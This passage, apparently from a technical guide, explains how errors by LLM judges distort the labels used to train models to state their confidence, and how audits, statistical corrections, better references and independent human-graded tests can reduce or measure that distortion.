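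This experiment is also indirect evidence, because it changed a threshold rather than training a model's confidence. The LoVeC study's comparison of two judges, described earlier, comes closer because its model learned to state its confidence. But the study didn't establish each judge's $a$ and $b$, so it can't test the formula either. A direct test would start with human-graded answers, add false acceptances and false rejections at several known rates, and train a separate copy of the model on each set of labels. If the formula holds, confidence measured against the human grades should switch from too high to too low near $a/(a+b)$, and that point should move when the rates change.

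## Reducing and correcting errors in the labels

Judges mislabel answers for different reasons, and fixing one kind of error may not fix another. Repeated grading reduces random variation, a better reference gives the judge knowledge it lacks, and a statistical correction adjusts averages for the errors that remain. The correction comes last because it uses the judge's false-acceptance rate $a$ and false-rejection rate $b$, and any change to the judge can change both.

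### Repeated grading

A majority vote over repeated gradings helps only when the verdict varies. A developer can measure this variation without any human grading, for example by having the judge grade 200 answers five times each. If the verdict changes on only 8 answers, a majority vote can improve at most 4% of the labels.

A judge that keeps giving the same verdict isn't necessarily right. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested 14 models on 350 difficult pairs of responses, one correct and one subtly wrong. GPT-4o picked the correct response only about half the time. When the researchers had it judge each pair ten times and used the share of votes as its confidence, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.47, worse than the 0.39 it got by stating its confidence. These judges had no reference answer, so a judge that has one may do much better.

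### Panels of different judges

A panel of judges helps more than running one judge repeatedly if its members make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept 10% of wrong answers. If their errors are independent, at least two of them accept a wrong answer only 2.8% of the time. But if all three accept the same 6% of wrong answers, the majority's false-acceptance rate is about 6.5%, even if their other errors are independent. A faulty reference answer can cause such shared errors.

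Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, tests whether a panel should drop its weaker judges. The study used four sets of response pairs with known answers, with between 38 and 174 judges per set, and compared the full panel with the three, five or ten most accurate judges. It used half of each set to fit a curve that turned the combined votes into a probability. Before this step, dropping judges helped. On JudgeBench, the best three chose the right response 80.3% of the time, compared with 73.9% for the full panel. After it, the full panel had a lower, and therefore better, log loss than the best five (0.016 versus 0.019).

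Keeping weak judges is sound in theory, because a calibration step can learn to reverse the verdicts of a judge that is right only 30% of the time, making it right 70% of the time. The size of the improvement is harder to believe. Each wrong choice adds at least 0.69 to the log loss, so an average of 0.016 means that at most 2.3% of choices were wrong, compared with 26% before calibration. A smooth three-parameter curve shouldn't normally be able to remove that many errors. Possibly the right response had the same label in most pairs, so the curve could predict the label without the judges. Until someone reproduces the result, it is weak evidence for using dozens of judges.

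For confidence labels, a small panel of judge models from different developers is a sensible start. Whoever produces the labels can combine the judges' votes into one verdict by a fixed rule, such as a majority, and audit that verdict as if it came from a single judge.

### Better references and human grading

More votes won't help if none of the judges can answer the question correctly. Giving them a correct reference or a relevant source can help, as the physics study and *No Free Labels*, both discussed earlier, showed. When judges reject an answer that looks right, the reference is worth checking before anyone changes the prompt.

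People can then grade the answers on which the judges still disagree, but this gets expensive. Suppose a model gives 3,000 wrong answers and 7,000 right ones. Each of two judges accepts 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. Both judges accept the same 6% of the wrong answers and reject the same 3% of the right ones. They disagree on 240 wrong answers and 280 right ones, so people have to grade 520 answers. Grading them lowers $a$ from 10% to 6% and $b$ from 5% to 3%.

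The remaining errors are all on answers where the judges agree. The developer therefore needs to audit some of those answers too, because auditing only the disputed ones doesn't measure how often both judges are wrong.

### Correcting an average

As the previous section explained, a judge accepts a share $q = a + (1-a-b)\,p$ of answers whose true chance of being right is $p$. Solving for $p$ gives

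$$p = \frac{q-a}{1-a-b}$$

If a judge with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$ accepts 27% of a group of answers, the corrected share is $0.17/0.85 = 0.20$. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, trace this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978), who used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

The formula can also correct single verdicts. An acceptance, which is normally labelled 1, becomes $0.90/0.85 \approx 1.06$, and a rejection becomes $-0.10/0.85 \approx -0.12$. These numbers look absurd as probabilities, but they have the right averages. The judge accepts 95% of right answers and rejects the other 5%, so the average corrected label for a right answer is

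$$0.95 \times 1.06 + 0.05 \times (-0.12) \approx 1$$

The same calculation gives 0 for a wrong answer. If $\tilde{y}$ is the corrected label and $c$ is the stated confidence, the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(c-\tilde{y})^2\bigr] = (c-p)^2 + \text{Var}(\tilde{y})$$

The second term doesn't depend on $c$, so the model does best by stating $p$. ConfTuner's loss, which applies squared error to the confidence tokens, would therefore work with these labels. However, corrected labels are noisier than perfect ones. At $p = 0.20$, their variance is 0.27 rather than 0.16, so the developer needs about 1.7 times as many labels for an equally precise average.

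Natarajan and colleagues (2013) developed this kind of correction for training in general. They replace the loss on each noisy label with a weighted combination of the losses for both possible labels. With logarithmic loss, however, one of the weights can cause trouble. For an accepted answer, the corrected loss is

$$-1.06\log c + 0.06\log(1-c)$$

which falls without limit as $c$ approaches 1. A model that memorizes its training examples could exploit this by becoming certain of every accepted answer.

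It is safer to adjust the model's confidence than the label. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) describes image classifiers trained with an extra layer that imitates the label errors and is removed after training. For confidence training, the layer would turn $c$ into $a + (1-a-b)\,c$ before the loss compares it with the judge's verdict. A stated 20% would become 27%, which matches how often the judge accepts such answers. This is equivalent to correcting the labels when the loss is squared error, apart from a constant factor, and it avoids the problem above when the loss is logarithmic.

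### Writing corrected labels as text

A corrected label of 106% can't serve as a stated confidence, and clipping the corrected labels to the range 0 to 1 would restore the original verdicts. If the training text has to contain a percentage, the developer should average the verdicts first and then correct the average.

The groups need to be large. Suppose the model is always wrong on a question and the judge grades ten of its answers. About 35% of the time, the judge rejects all ten, which gives a corrected average of −0.12. Raising these negative values to 0 would give such questions an average label of about 4%, when the correct label is 0.

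Pooling answers that the model gives equally often avoids most of this problem. *Uncertainty Distillation* groups answers this way in its "calibrate" step, described earlier. If the judge accepts 61% of the answers in one group, the corrected label is $(0.61-0.10)/0.85 = 60\%$, and the developer can write "60%" or the matching phrase after each answer in that group.

### When the correction fails

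**The judge is too inaccurate.** The formula divides by $1-a-b$, so it magnifies errors in $q$ when $a+b$ is close to 1. If $a$ and $b$ are both 0.40, an error of one percentage point in $q$ becomes an error of five points in $p$. When $a+b=1$, the formula divides by zero, so no correction is possible.

**The audit set is too small.** Lee and colleagues give the approximate variance of a corrected average. With $n$ judge verdicts and an audit of $m_0$ wrong answers and $m_1$ right ones, it is

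$$\frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\dfrac{a(1-a)}{m_0} + p^2\,\dfrac{b(1-b)}{m_1}}{(1-a-b)^2}$$

Suppose the judge has graded 1,000 answers with a true accuracy of 20% and produced a label of 27%, which is 7 points too high. If people have audited 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected label has a 95% margin of error of about 6.5 points, nearly as large as the error it is meant to remove. Almost three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about $a$, the rate at which the judge marks wrong answers as right. If the audit estimate of $a$ were 20% instead of 10%, the corrected label would be 9%, which is further from the true accuracy than the original label.

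**Error rates differ between groups.** In the earlier example of plain and polished answers, $b$ is 5% for both styles, but $a$ is 5% for plain answers and 25% for polished ones. With equal numbers of each, the overall $a$ is 15%:

| Style | True accuracy | Judge accepts | Corrected with overall rates | Corrected with separate rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 41% | 32.5% | 40% |
| Polished | 40% | 53% | 47.5% | 40% |

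Correcting with the judge's overall error rates gives the right average but widens the false gap between the styles from 12 points to 15. Using separate error rates for each style removes the gap. The same applies to comparisons between topics or between answering models.

But each group needs its own audit. With 75 wrong answers in a group and an $a$ of 10%, the margin of error on $a$ is about 7 percentage points. Using two or three groups that the developer has reason to expect will differ is usually better than searching a small audit for differences. If hedging causes the difference, removing hedges before grading may work better than any correction.

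### Getting more from a small audit

Lee and colleagues tested the formula in simulations with $a = 0.30$, $b = 0.10$ and 200 audited answers. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time, while intervals based on uncorrected verdicts almost never did. They then estimated how often six chatbots won comparisons on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two responses. GPT-4.1-mini was the judge, and a tenth of the human votes served as the audit. The intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

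They also worked out how to divide the human grades. If $a$ and $b$ are both small, the interval for overall accuracy is shortest when

$$\frac{m_0}{m_1} \approx \frac{1-q}{q}\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}$$

For a judge that accepts 70% of answers, with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$, this gives about 113 wrong answers and 187 right ones out of 300. But low confidence labels depend mostly on $a$, so estimating them well takes more wrong answers. For answers with a true accuracy of 20%, the variance formula implies that the audit should contain about five and a half times as many wrong answers as right ones. In practice, this means auditing more of the accepted answers, as explained earlier.

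People who only want to estimate overall accuracy may not need the judge. On Chatbot Arena, all seven judges that Lee and colleagues compared gave less precise estimates than the same human grades did on their own. By their formula, a judge with $a = b = 0.10$ helps only if the true accuracy is between about 17% and 83%. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough to help. Training still needs the judge because it takes thousands of labels, far more than most teams can pay people to produce.

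In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate the model's failure rate and the judge's two error rates together. They choose the values that best fit both the human grades and the much larger set of judge verdicts, while keeping each error rate within a range supported by the human grades. If the judge accepts 1 of 10 audited wrong answers, the range for $a$, the rate at which it accepts wrong answers, is about 6% to 29%. If it accepts 10 of 100, the range narrows to about 7% to 14%. These are 75% intervals, so the true rate can easily lie outside them.

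This lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods on tests of toxic-comment classification and unsafe responses. Estimating separate rates for different levels of judge confidence lowered that error by up to about 30%. A 9% reduction in squared error makes the typical error only about 5% smaller, so the method can't replace a larger audit.

Lee and colleagues estimated win rates, and Shen and colleagues estimated failure rates. Neither study tested training labels. Their methods should also work for estimating the average label across a large group of answers, but they don't identify which individual verdicts are wrong.

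### Using the judge's own probability

A label between 0 and 1, called a soft label, can reflect how sure the judge is. If the judge accepts an answer and its verdict has a 90% chance of being right, the label is 0.90. If it rejects an answer and that verdict has a 70% chance of being right, the label is 0.30.

The judge's raw confidence is a poor source for the labels. In Tian and colleagues' JudgeBench test, GPT-4o's expected calibration error was 0.45 even when they took its confidence from its output token probabilities.

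In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe, a simple model that reads a judge's internal activations and predicts whether its verdict is right. They trained it on pairs of responses, using the Brier score as the loss. For Llama 70B on questions with objectively correct answers, the probe's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.025, compared with 0.131 for stated confidence and 0.208 for agreement among ten gradings. The probe also did better on JudgeBench, which wasn't in its training data, but did worse on the easier RewardBench (0.067 versus 0.045 for stated confidence) because its confidence estimates were too low. A probe needs access to the judge's activations, which a commercial API may not provide.

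Even a calibrated judge can produce misleading soft labels. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time overall, and the judge has $a = 0.10$ and $b = 0.05$. Of the answers the judge accepts, 96% are right, and of those it rejects, 11% are right. Using 0.96 and 0.11 as labels may seem like an improvement on 1 and 0, but it makes the averages worse for both hard and easy questions:

| True chance of being right | Average label, 1 or 0 | Average label, 0.96 or 0.11 |
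|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 34% |
| 90% | 86.5% | 84% |

The soft labels are calibrated across all questions together, but an accepted answer is much less likely to be right when the question is hard than when it is easy. A judge's probability can be accurate for both kinds of question only if it also reflects how hard the question is. The developer should therefore check soft labels separately on questions the model usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.

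Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found a similar problem when they used a judge's probabilities as training rewards. They asked the judge whether mathematics answers were correct, without showing it reference answers, and calibrated its probabilities with 1,024 labelled answers from other models. Training Qwen3-1.7B with these rewards raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as with rewards from the answer key. But on problems that the model had mostly failed before training, the judge gave an average probability of 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were right.

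A model trained to state confidence from those probabilities would learn to be overconfident about the hardest problems. Agnihotri and Kapoor didn't test this directly, because they trained for accuracy rather than stated confidence. They also work for the company that built the judge, and nobody else appears to have repeated the test. Radharapu and colleagues didn't use their probe's output as training labels.

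### Discarding uncertain answers

Dropping every answer on which the judge is unsure can leave mostly easy questions. The training data then has few examples that call for low confidence, even if all the remaining labels are right.

It can also change the labels for the hard questions that stay in. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time on a group of questions. Many of its wrong answers are near misses, so the judge is unsure about half of them but only a tenth of the right ones. After filtering, the share of right answers is

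$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.2}{0.9 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 31\%$$

The model would learn to state 31% instead of 20%, although the judge graded every remaining answer correctly.

Filtering out answers is safer when the reason for removing them is unrelated to whether they are right. For example, a question with a faulty reference answer can be removed along with all the answers to it. For other uncertain cases, people can grade a random sample of the answers the filter would remove. If the share of right answers in that sample differs from the share among kept answers to similar questions, the filter will distort the labels. It is then usually better to keep the uncertain answers and correct the group's average.

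### Recalibrating the finished model

A developer can also correct the model's confidence after training by having people grade some of its answers and fitting a curve that maps stated confidence to accuracy. A program then uses the curve to adjust each stated confidence before the user sees it. If there are only a hundred or so human grades, the curve should have just one or two parameters, because a more flexible one would fit chance patterns in the grades.

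If the model has learned the judge's acceptance rate exactly, the correction formula gives the right curve, and a stated 27% becomes 20%. If the training labels were already corrected, applying the formula again would be a mistake, because it would turn the 20% into 12%.

Judge verdicts can supplement the human grades, but using them uncorrected is risky. Penso found that a standard recalibration method, fitted to wrong labels, could leave an image classifier worse calibrated than before. To fix this, he sorted answers into bins by confidence, corrected the measured accuracy in each bin, and then recalibrated. If the judge accepts 78% of the answers in the 90% confidence bin, the corrected accuracy is $(0.78-0.10)/0.85 = 80\%$.

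On medical images, this worked about as well as recalibrating with clean labels. The main version of the method assumes that errors occur at random at a known rate, which may not be true of real judges' errors. It needs only the average accuracy in each bin, so it doesn't have to identify which labels are wrong.

Recalibration maps each confidence level to a new number, but it can't separate answers that share a level. If training on a biased judge's labels has led the model to state 50% for both hedged answers that are usually right and polished answers that are usually wrong, both kinds will get the same new number. An increasing recalibration curve can't improve AUROC either, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

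### What to do with 300 human grades

None of the studies above used audit-corrected labels to train a model to state its confidence, so the following plan is based more on the calculations than on direct tests.

1. **Improve the judge without using human grades.** Balance the examples in its prompt, hide stated confidence, and check that it accepts copied references and rejects meaningless replies. Grade some answers repeatedly to see whether a majority vote would help, and add a judge from another developer.
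2. **Spend 50 grades on disputed answers.** Use them to find broken references and missing grading rules, then fix those. Leave these 50 answers out of the audit, because they are not a random sample.
3. **Freeze the judge and spend 150 grades on the audit.** If the judge accepts about 70% of answers, grade roughly 110 accepted and 40 rejected ones, chosen at random within each group. In the earlier audit example, where $a$ was 14% and $b$ was 6%, this gives margins of about 9 and 4 points.
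4. **Decide whether to correct the labels.** Compare the predicted distortion, $a-(a+b)\,p$, with the standard error of the corrected label, which is about half its 95% margin. For questions with a 20% chance of a right answer, the example gives a distortion of 10 points and a standard error of about 5, so correction is worthwhile. If the distortion is only 3 points, leave the labels alone. If $a+b$ is above about 0.5, find a better judge or better references instead.
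5. **Choose how to apply the correction.** Use corrected verdicts with a squared-error loss. If the training text has to state a percentage, correct the averages of large groups first. Use separate error rates only for a large difference that the developer expected before the audit.
6. **Keep 100 grades for the finished model.** Apply them to its answers to new questions. They can reveal a gap between average confidence and accuracy of more than about 8 points. If there is one, record it before recalibrating, because grades used to fit the new curve can't also test it.

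A team that finds almost no errors in step 3 can skip the correction and move any unused grades to step 6. If the audit finds many errors of one kind, such as incomplete dates marked correct, it is better to fix the grading rule behind them and regrade everything than to correct for them statistically. The team would then have to audit the repaired judge again, using some of the last 100 grades.

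## Checking the trained model's confidence independently

A model that has learned a judge's mistakes looks well calibrated when the same judge grades the test. Suppose half the test questions are hard, with a 20% chance of a right answer, and half are easy, with a 90% chance. The judge has a false-acceptance rate $a$ of 10% and a false-rejection rate $b$ of 5%, so, by the formula derived earlier, its labels have taught the model to state 27% and 86.5%. The table compares this model with one that states the true chances:

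| Stated confidence | ECE, judge's verdicts | ECE, true verdicts | Brier score, judge's verdicts | Brier score, true verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% and 86.5% | 0 | 0.053 | 0.157 | 0.128 |
| 20% and 90% | 0.053 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.125 |

Grading with the judge's verdicts makes the model that is off by about 5 points look perfectly calibrated, and adds an apparent error of 5 points to the model that really is calibrated. More test questions don't help, because they only measure the judge's acceptance rates more precisely. Even comparing the miscalibrated model's average confidence (56.75%) with its true accuracy (55%) would reveal little, because its two errors partly cancel.

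### When judge errors change which method looks best

Developers also use test grades to compare methods of estimating confidence, usually by AUROC. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove that judge errors distort the ranking of methods only if the errors are related to the confidence scores.

Suppose they are unrelated, so the judge is equally likely to misgrade a wrong answer whatever confidence it carries, and likewise for right answers. If $u$ is the share of accepted answers that are right and $v$ is the share of rejected answers that are wrong, the result simplifies to

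$$\text{measured AUROC} = 0.5 + (u+v-1)(\text{true AUROC} - 0.5)$$

Every method's AUROC shrinks towards 0.5 by the same proportion, so apart from sampling noise the ranking stays the same as long as $u+v$ is above 1. In the example above, $u$ is 0.92 and $v$ is 0.94, so a true AUROC of 0.85 comes out as 0.80. Calibration rankings can still change. The errors in that example are unrelated to confidence in this sense, but they reversed the comparison by ECE and Brier score.

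The ranking itself becomes unreliable when the judge's errors and the model's confidence scores share a cause. In the earlier example of plain and polished answers, a model was right 40% of the time in both styles but learned to state 41% confidence for plain answers and 53% for polished ones. Its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, so its true AUROC is 0.50. If the judge whose labels trained the model also graded a test set with equal numbers of each style, the measured AUROC would be 0.56.

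Santilli and colleagues tested 8 uncertainty methods with 7 measures of correctness, on 4 datasets and 4 models, and found that answer length can affect both confidence and correctness scores. One method multiplies together the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Because each probability is below 1, longer answers get lower confidence. Word-overlap scores also fall as an answer gets longer, even if it is right. When a long, correct answer is marked wrong for this reason, the method's low confidence in it counts as a success. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty score, was competitive under the word-overlap measures but came last when judge models graded the answers.

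To find out which measures to trust, Santilli and colleagues had four people grade each of 450 answers. The judge models agreed best with the human grades and were least affected by answer length. All 450 answers were short and came from one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, so the study is good evidence for replacing word overlap with a judge on short answers but weaker evidence for doing so on long ones. The study didn't test verbalized confidence, but Santilli and colleagues suggest that vocabulary or writing style could be the shared cause there, which seems plausible given how strongly hedges affected some judges in EMBER.

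They also warn against using one model both as the judge and as part of the confidence method, because the two sets of errors are then likely to be correlated, which may make the method look better than it is. They expect the effect to be limited, since judges err fairly rarely. They did this in their own comparison, where they trained one of the methods, a probe, on verdicts from Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the prompted judge. The same concern applies to a model fine-tuned on a judge's labels.

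### Choosing the grader after seeing the results

A researcher who tries several graders can also make a method look better by reporting only the most favorable result. In *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of grader can change a method's ranking. Perplexity, a simple score based on token probabilities, ranked among the top three methods in 12.5% of cases when they averaged over several judges, and in 44.4% when they picked the grader most favorable to it.

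One recommendation is to calculate AUROC separately with several judges and prompts, then average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the estimate could reach 0.04, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods might come from the choice of judge. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation. But Feng and colleagues point out that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

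Ielanskyi and colleagues also suggest testing on tasks that a program can check exactly, such as writing code. This removes judge error and makes a good extra test. It can't replace a test on open-ended questions, because a model that is well calibrated on code may be badly calibrated on history.

### How grading errors reverse a choice between confidence rules

The confidence adjustments described earlier, which Feng and colleagues chose using exact-match labels, did worse than the models' stated confidence when scored against human labels. The researchers had fitted adjustment curves on some of their 300 questions, chosen the rule with the best Brier score on others, and kept 90 for the final test. With exact-match labels, leaving the stated confidence unchanged never scored best.

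For example, the model gave one correct answer with 100% confidence. The adjustment curve lowered this to 72%, and exact matching marked the answer wrong because its wording differed from the reference.

| Grader | Verdict | Squared error at 100% | Squared error at 72% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Wrong | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| People | Right | 0 | 0.08 |

The false rejection makes the lower confidence look much better. Exact matching made 48 errors in the test, all false rejections, so each one favored whichever rule gave the answer lower confidence. Accepting any answer that contained the reference produced 19 false rejections and 2 false acceptances, whose effects could partly offset each other.

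The wrong choice would also affect users. After the adjustment, a system that shows only answers with at least 80% confidence hides the answer in the table. Out of every 100 test answers, the chosen rules hid about 57 more right answers than the unadjusted confidence did, but only 8 more wrong ones. The Brier score worsened much less on new questions, so these figures may overstate the usual harm.

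### Systematic and fluctuating errors

Exact matching always gives the same verdict, but a judge model may not. Feng and colleagues therefore split a judge's error on answer $i$ in run $r$ into two parts:

$$s_i^{(r)} - Y_i = d_i + \varepsilon_i^{(r)}$$

Here $s_i^{(r)}$ is the judge's score and $Y_i$ is the human verdict. The systematic error, $d_i$, is the judge's average error over many runs, and $\varepsilon_i^{(r)}$ is the fluctuation around it. If a judge scores a correct answer 0.6, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8, its systematic error is about −0.3 and the fluctuations are 0.1 in either direction. Fluctuations can reverse only close comparisons. Averaging $R$ independent runs divides their typical size by $\sqrt{R}$ but leaves the systematic error of −0.3 unchanged.

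The output format affected the judge's systematic error. Feng and colleagues made 48 comparisons between confidence rules, using different pairs of rules and groups of answers. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored answers on a five-point scale, its systematic error favoured the wrong rule in 29 of them. When it only picked a type of error, which a fixed table converted into a score, this happened in 4. With MiniMax M3.1 Flash as the judge, the counts were 21 and 4. The comparisons overlap, so these counts don't prove that one format is better.

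Missing verdicts can also distort a comparison. For four earlier graders, between 79% and 89% of the answers marked "cannot judge" were correct. These percentages are rough because each grader marked fewer than 30 answers this way. Still, anyone who drops such answers from a test should have people grade some of them first.

### FactForm, a grader that looks up the facts

A judge that sees only the reference can't easily rescue a right answer that the reference omits. Feng and colleagues collected 26 such answers. Judges with only the references gave them average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. This led to FactForm, which works in three steps:

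1. **Look up the facts.** A language model sees only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A second call turns the results into a short note, or reports that they don't settle the question. The answer plays no part in this step, so it can't influence which facts the search finds.
2. **Fill in a form.** The judge records whether the answer commits to one candidate, how it compares with the references, whether the note supports it, and whether it includes a false statement about the thing asked. The judge falls back on its own knowledge only if the answer differs from the references and the note doesn't help. It also estimates the probability that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer.
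3. **Calculate the score.** A program converts the form into a score using fixed values.

| Result of the form | Value |
|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports it | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts it | 0 |
| Less precise than the references, no help from the note | 0.85 |
| Only some of the requested items, no help from the note | 0.6 |
| Different from the references, no help from the note | 0.75, 0.5 or 0 if the judge thinks it is right, is unsure, or thinks it is wrong |
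| Several candidates without a choice | 0.25 |
| No answer | 0 |

A false statement about the thing asked cuts the value to a quarter. If $B$ is the result and $h$ is the judge's probability estimate, the final score is

$$s = 0.9B + 0.1h$$

For example, the reference answer for the largest city in Ohio is Cleveland, which is out of date. An ordinary judge gave "Columbus" a score of 0, while FactForm gave it 1.00 because the note supported Columbus. But the note can also lead FactForm to give a wrong answer a high score. The reference answer for the number of a gale on the Beaufort wind scale is 8, but FactForm gave "9" a score of 0.98 because its note loosely described a gale as covering both 8 and 9.

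Feng and colleagues fixed the method in advance and tested it on 998 new answers. People graded 400 of these by looking up the facts. Balanced error, which averages the score lost on right answers and the score given to wrong ones, was 0.077 for FactForm and 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. FactForm's scores also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with at most 0.930 for the other graders.

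Almost all of the gain came from rejecting fewer right answers. FactForm gave wrong answers an average score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from a judge that answered only right or wrong. Training confidence on FactForm's scores could therefore increase overconfidence on hard questions. The values in the table aren't calibrated either. Answers that offered several candidates get 0.25, though people accepted 69% of them, and answers that only the note supported get 1, though people accepted 81%. Developers who want to use FactForm's scores as confidence labels should first replace these values with measured acceptance rates.

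The results also depend on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the answers that every grader scored, compared with about 0.05 for the ordinary judges. This difference could be due to chance. FactForm also costs about four times as much as an ordinary judge, though only a third of a cent per answer. Giving the note to an ordinary judge is cheaper, and it reduced the balanced error of the three judges tested by 0.017 to 0.019.

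There is little evidence yet that FactForm leads to better choices between confidence rules. It picked the best rule on the answers used to develop FactForm. On the new answers, FactForm and most of the other graders narrowly missed the best rule, and FactForm's choice was worse by only 0.002 Brier points.

### Using one judge for training and another for testing

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, used different judges for the training and test answers as a precaution. They trained a small model to recognize when two answers to a question state the same fact, which helps measure how much a language model's sampled answers agree. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct marked the training answers right or wrong, and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct graded the test answers. Hoche and colleagues had no specific reason to suspect that the two sets of labels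 depended on each other, but they argue that using different judges rules this out.

Different judges make a dependency less likely, but they can't rule it out, because judges often make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten such judges provide about as much information as

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

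independent ones. If two judges each misgrade 10% of answers and their errors have this correlation, the second judge repeats about 29% of the first one's mistakes, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger correlations among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Errors were more alike among accurate models and among models with the same developer or base architecture. Picking a test judge from another developer should therefore reduce shared errors, but may reduce them less if both judges are very accurate. Switching to another type of judge may not remove them either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with two "decision models", a cheaper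 and faster kind of judge, and found that the two types tended to be wrong in the same places. Shared training data, literal reading and unclear grading conventions are possible causes, but the study couldn't separate them. A faulty reference answer is another possible cause, as it is for panels.

A calibration test can fail even if the two judges never misgrade the same answer, because ECE depends on how many answers the judge accepts at each confidence level. The table returns to the model that states 27% and 86.5%:

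| Test grader | Accepts, hard questions | Accepts, easy questions | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge with $a$ = 10%, $b$ = 5% | 27% | 86.5% | 0 |
| A stricter judge with $a$ = 3%, $b$ = 15% | 19.4% | 76.8% | 0.087 |
| Perfect grader | 20% | 90% | 0.053 |

A second judge with the same error rates hides the problem completely. The stricter judge makes the model look overconfident about everything, even though the model is underconfident on easy questions. If two judges give very different calibration results, at least one must be wrong, but similar results are only weak evidence that both are right. To measure calibration with a second judge, a developer has to audit that judge too and correct its acceptance rate at each confidence level.

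A second judge is more useful for AUROC. In the example of plain and polished answers, grading with a judge that doesn't share the first one's preference for polish would give an AUROC of about 0.50, which means the model's confidence didn't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

### How many human grades the test needs

Human grades on new answers provide an independent check, but a small sample can easily miss errors in the model's confidence. Detecting the 7-point error on hard questions takes about 125 graded answers with the same stated confidence, if the 95% margin of error is to be no larger than 7 points. Detecting the 3.5-point error on easy questions takes about 280, for a margin no larger than 3.5 points.

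ECE is also misleading in small samples because chance differences in either direction count as error. With 50 hard and 50 easy answers, a perfectly calibrated model would still have an average ECE of about 0.04. Reporting accuracy minus confidence at each level, with its sign and margin of error, is therefore better. With only 100 human grades, two broad levels are enough.

### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) turns recommendations from earlier research into 45 questions for anyone who uses a judge model. Several cover facts that are easy to lose, such as the judge's version, the date of access, and which other models and prompts the researchers tried. The date matters because a company can change a hosted model without notice. A list of the prompts tried helps readers assess whether the researchers picked the judge that gave the best result.

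Intervals for error rates should account for errors clustering on the same question. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) describes a judge that checked answers against lists of required elements. The judge accepted 10.4% of the missing elements and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. 5 of the 130 question-specific items accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. If an audit contains several answers to each question, the developer should resample whole questions when calculating the intervals, or they will probably be too narrow.

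Comparing the trained model with the original requires the judge's error rates on both, because training may change how a model writes. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to state whether they used the same audit for every model and to check whether the judge's accuracy differs between models. A clear difference is a strong sign that the same error rates shouldn't be used for both models.

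Separating the results by answer style can reveal errors that cancel out in the overall results. In the earlier example, the model states 50% confidence both for hedged answers that are usually right and for polished answers that are usually wrong.

A report on a model trained with judge-made labels should therefore include:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Judges | Model, version, settings and dates of use, for both training and testing |
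| Prompt | Full text, including examples and rules for awkward answers, plus any other prompts tried |
| Judge's errors | $a$ and $b$ with 95% intervals, the counts behind them, and the sampling method, for each model compared |
| Missing verdicts | How many there were, how the developer treated them, and how many were right in a human-graded sample |
| Corrections | Any correction to the labels or test results, and the error rates behind it |
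| Human-graded test | Number of answers, accuracy minus confidence at each level with intervals, Brier score and AUROC, next to the same results from the judge |
| Style and length | $a$, $b$ and accuracy minus confidence for hedged and plain answers, and for short and long ones |
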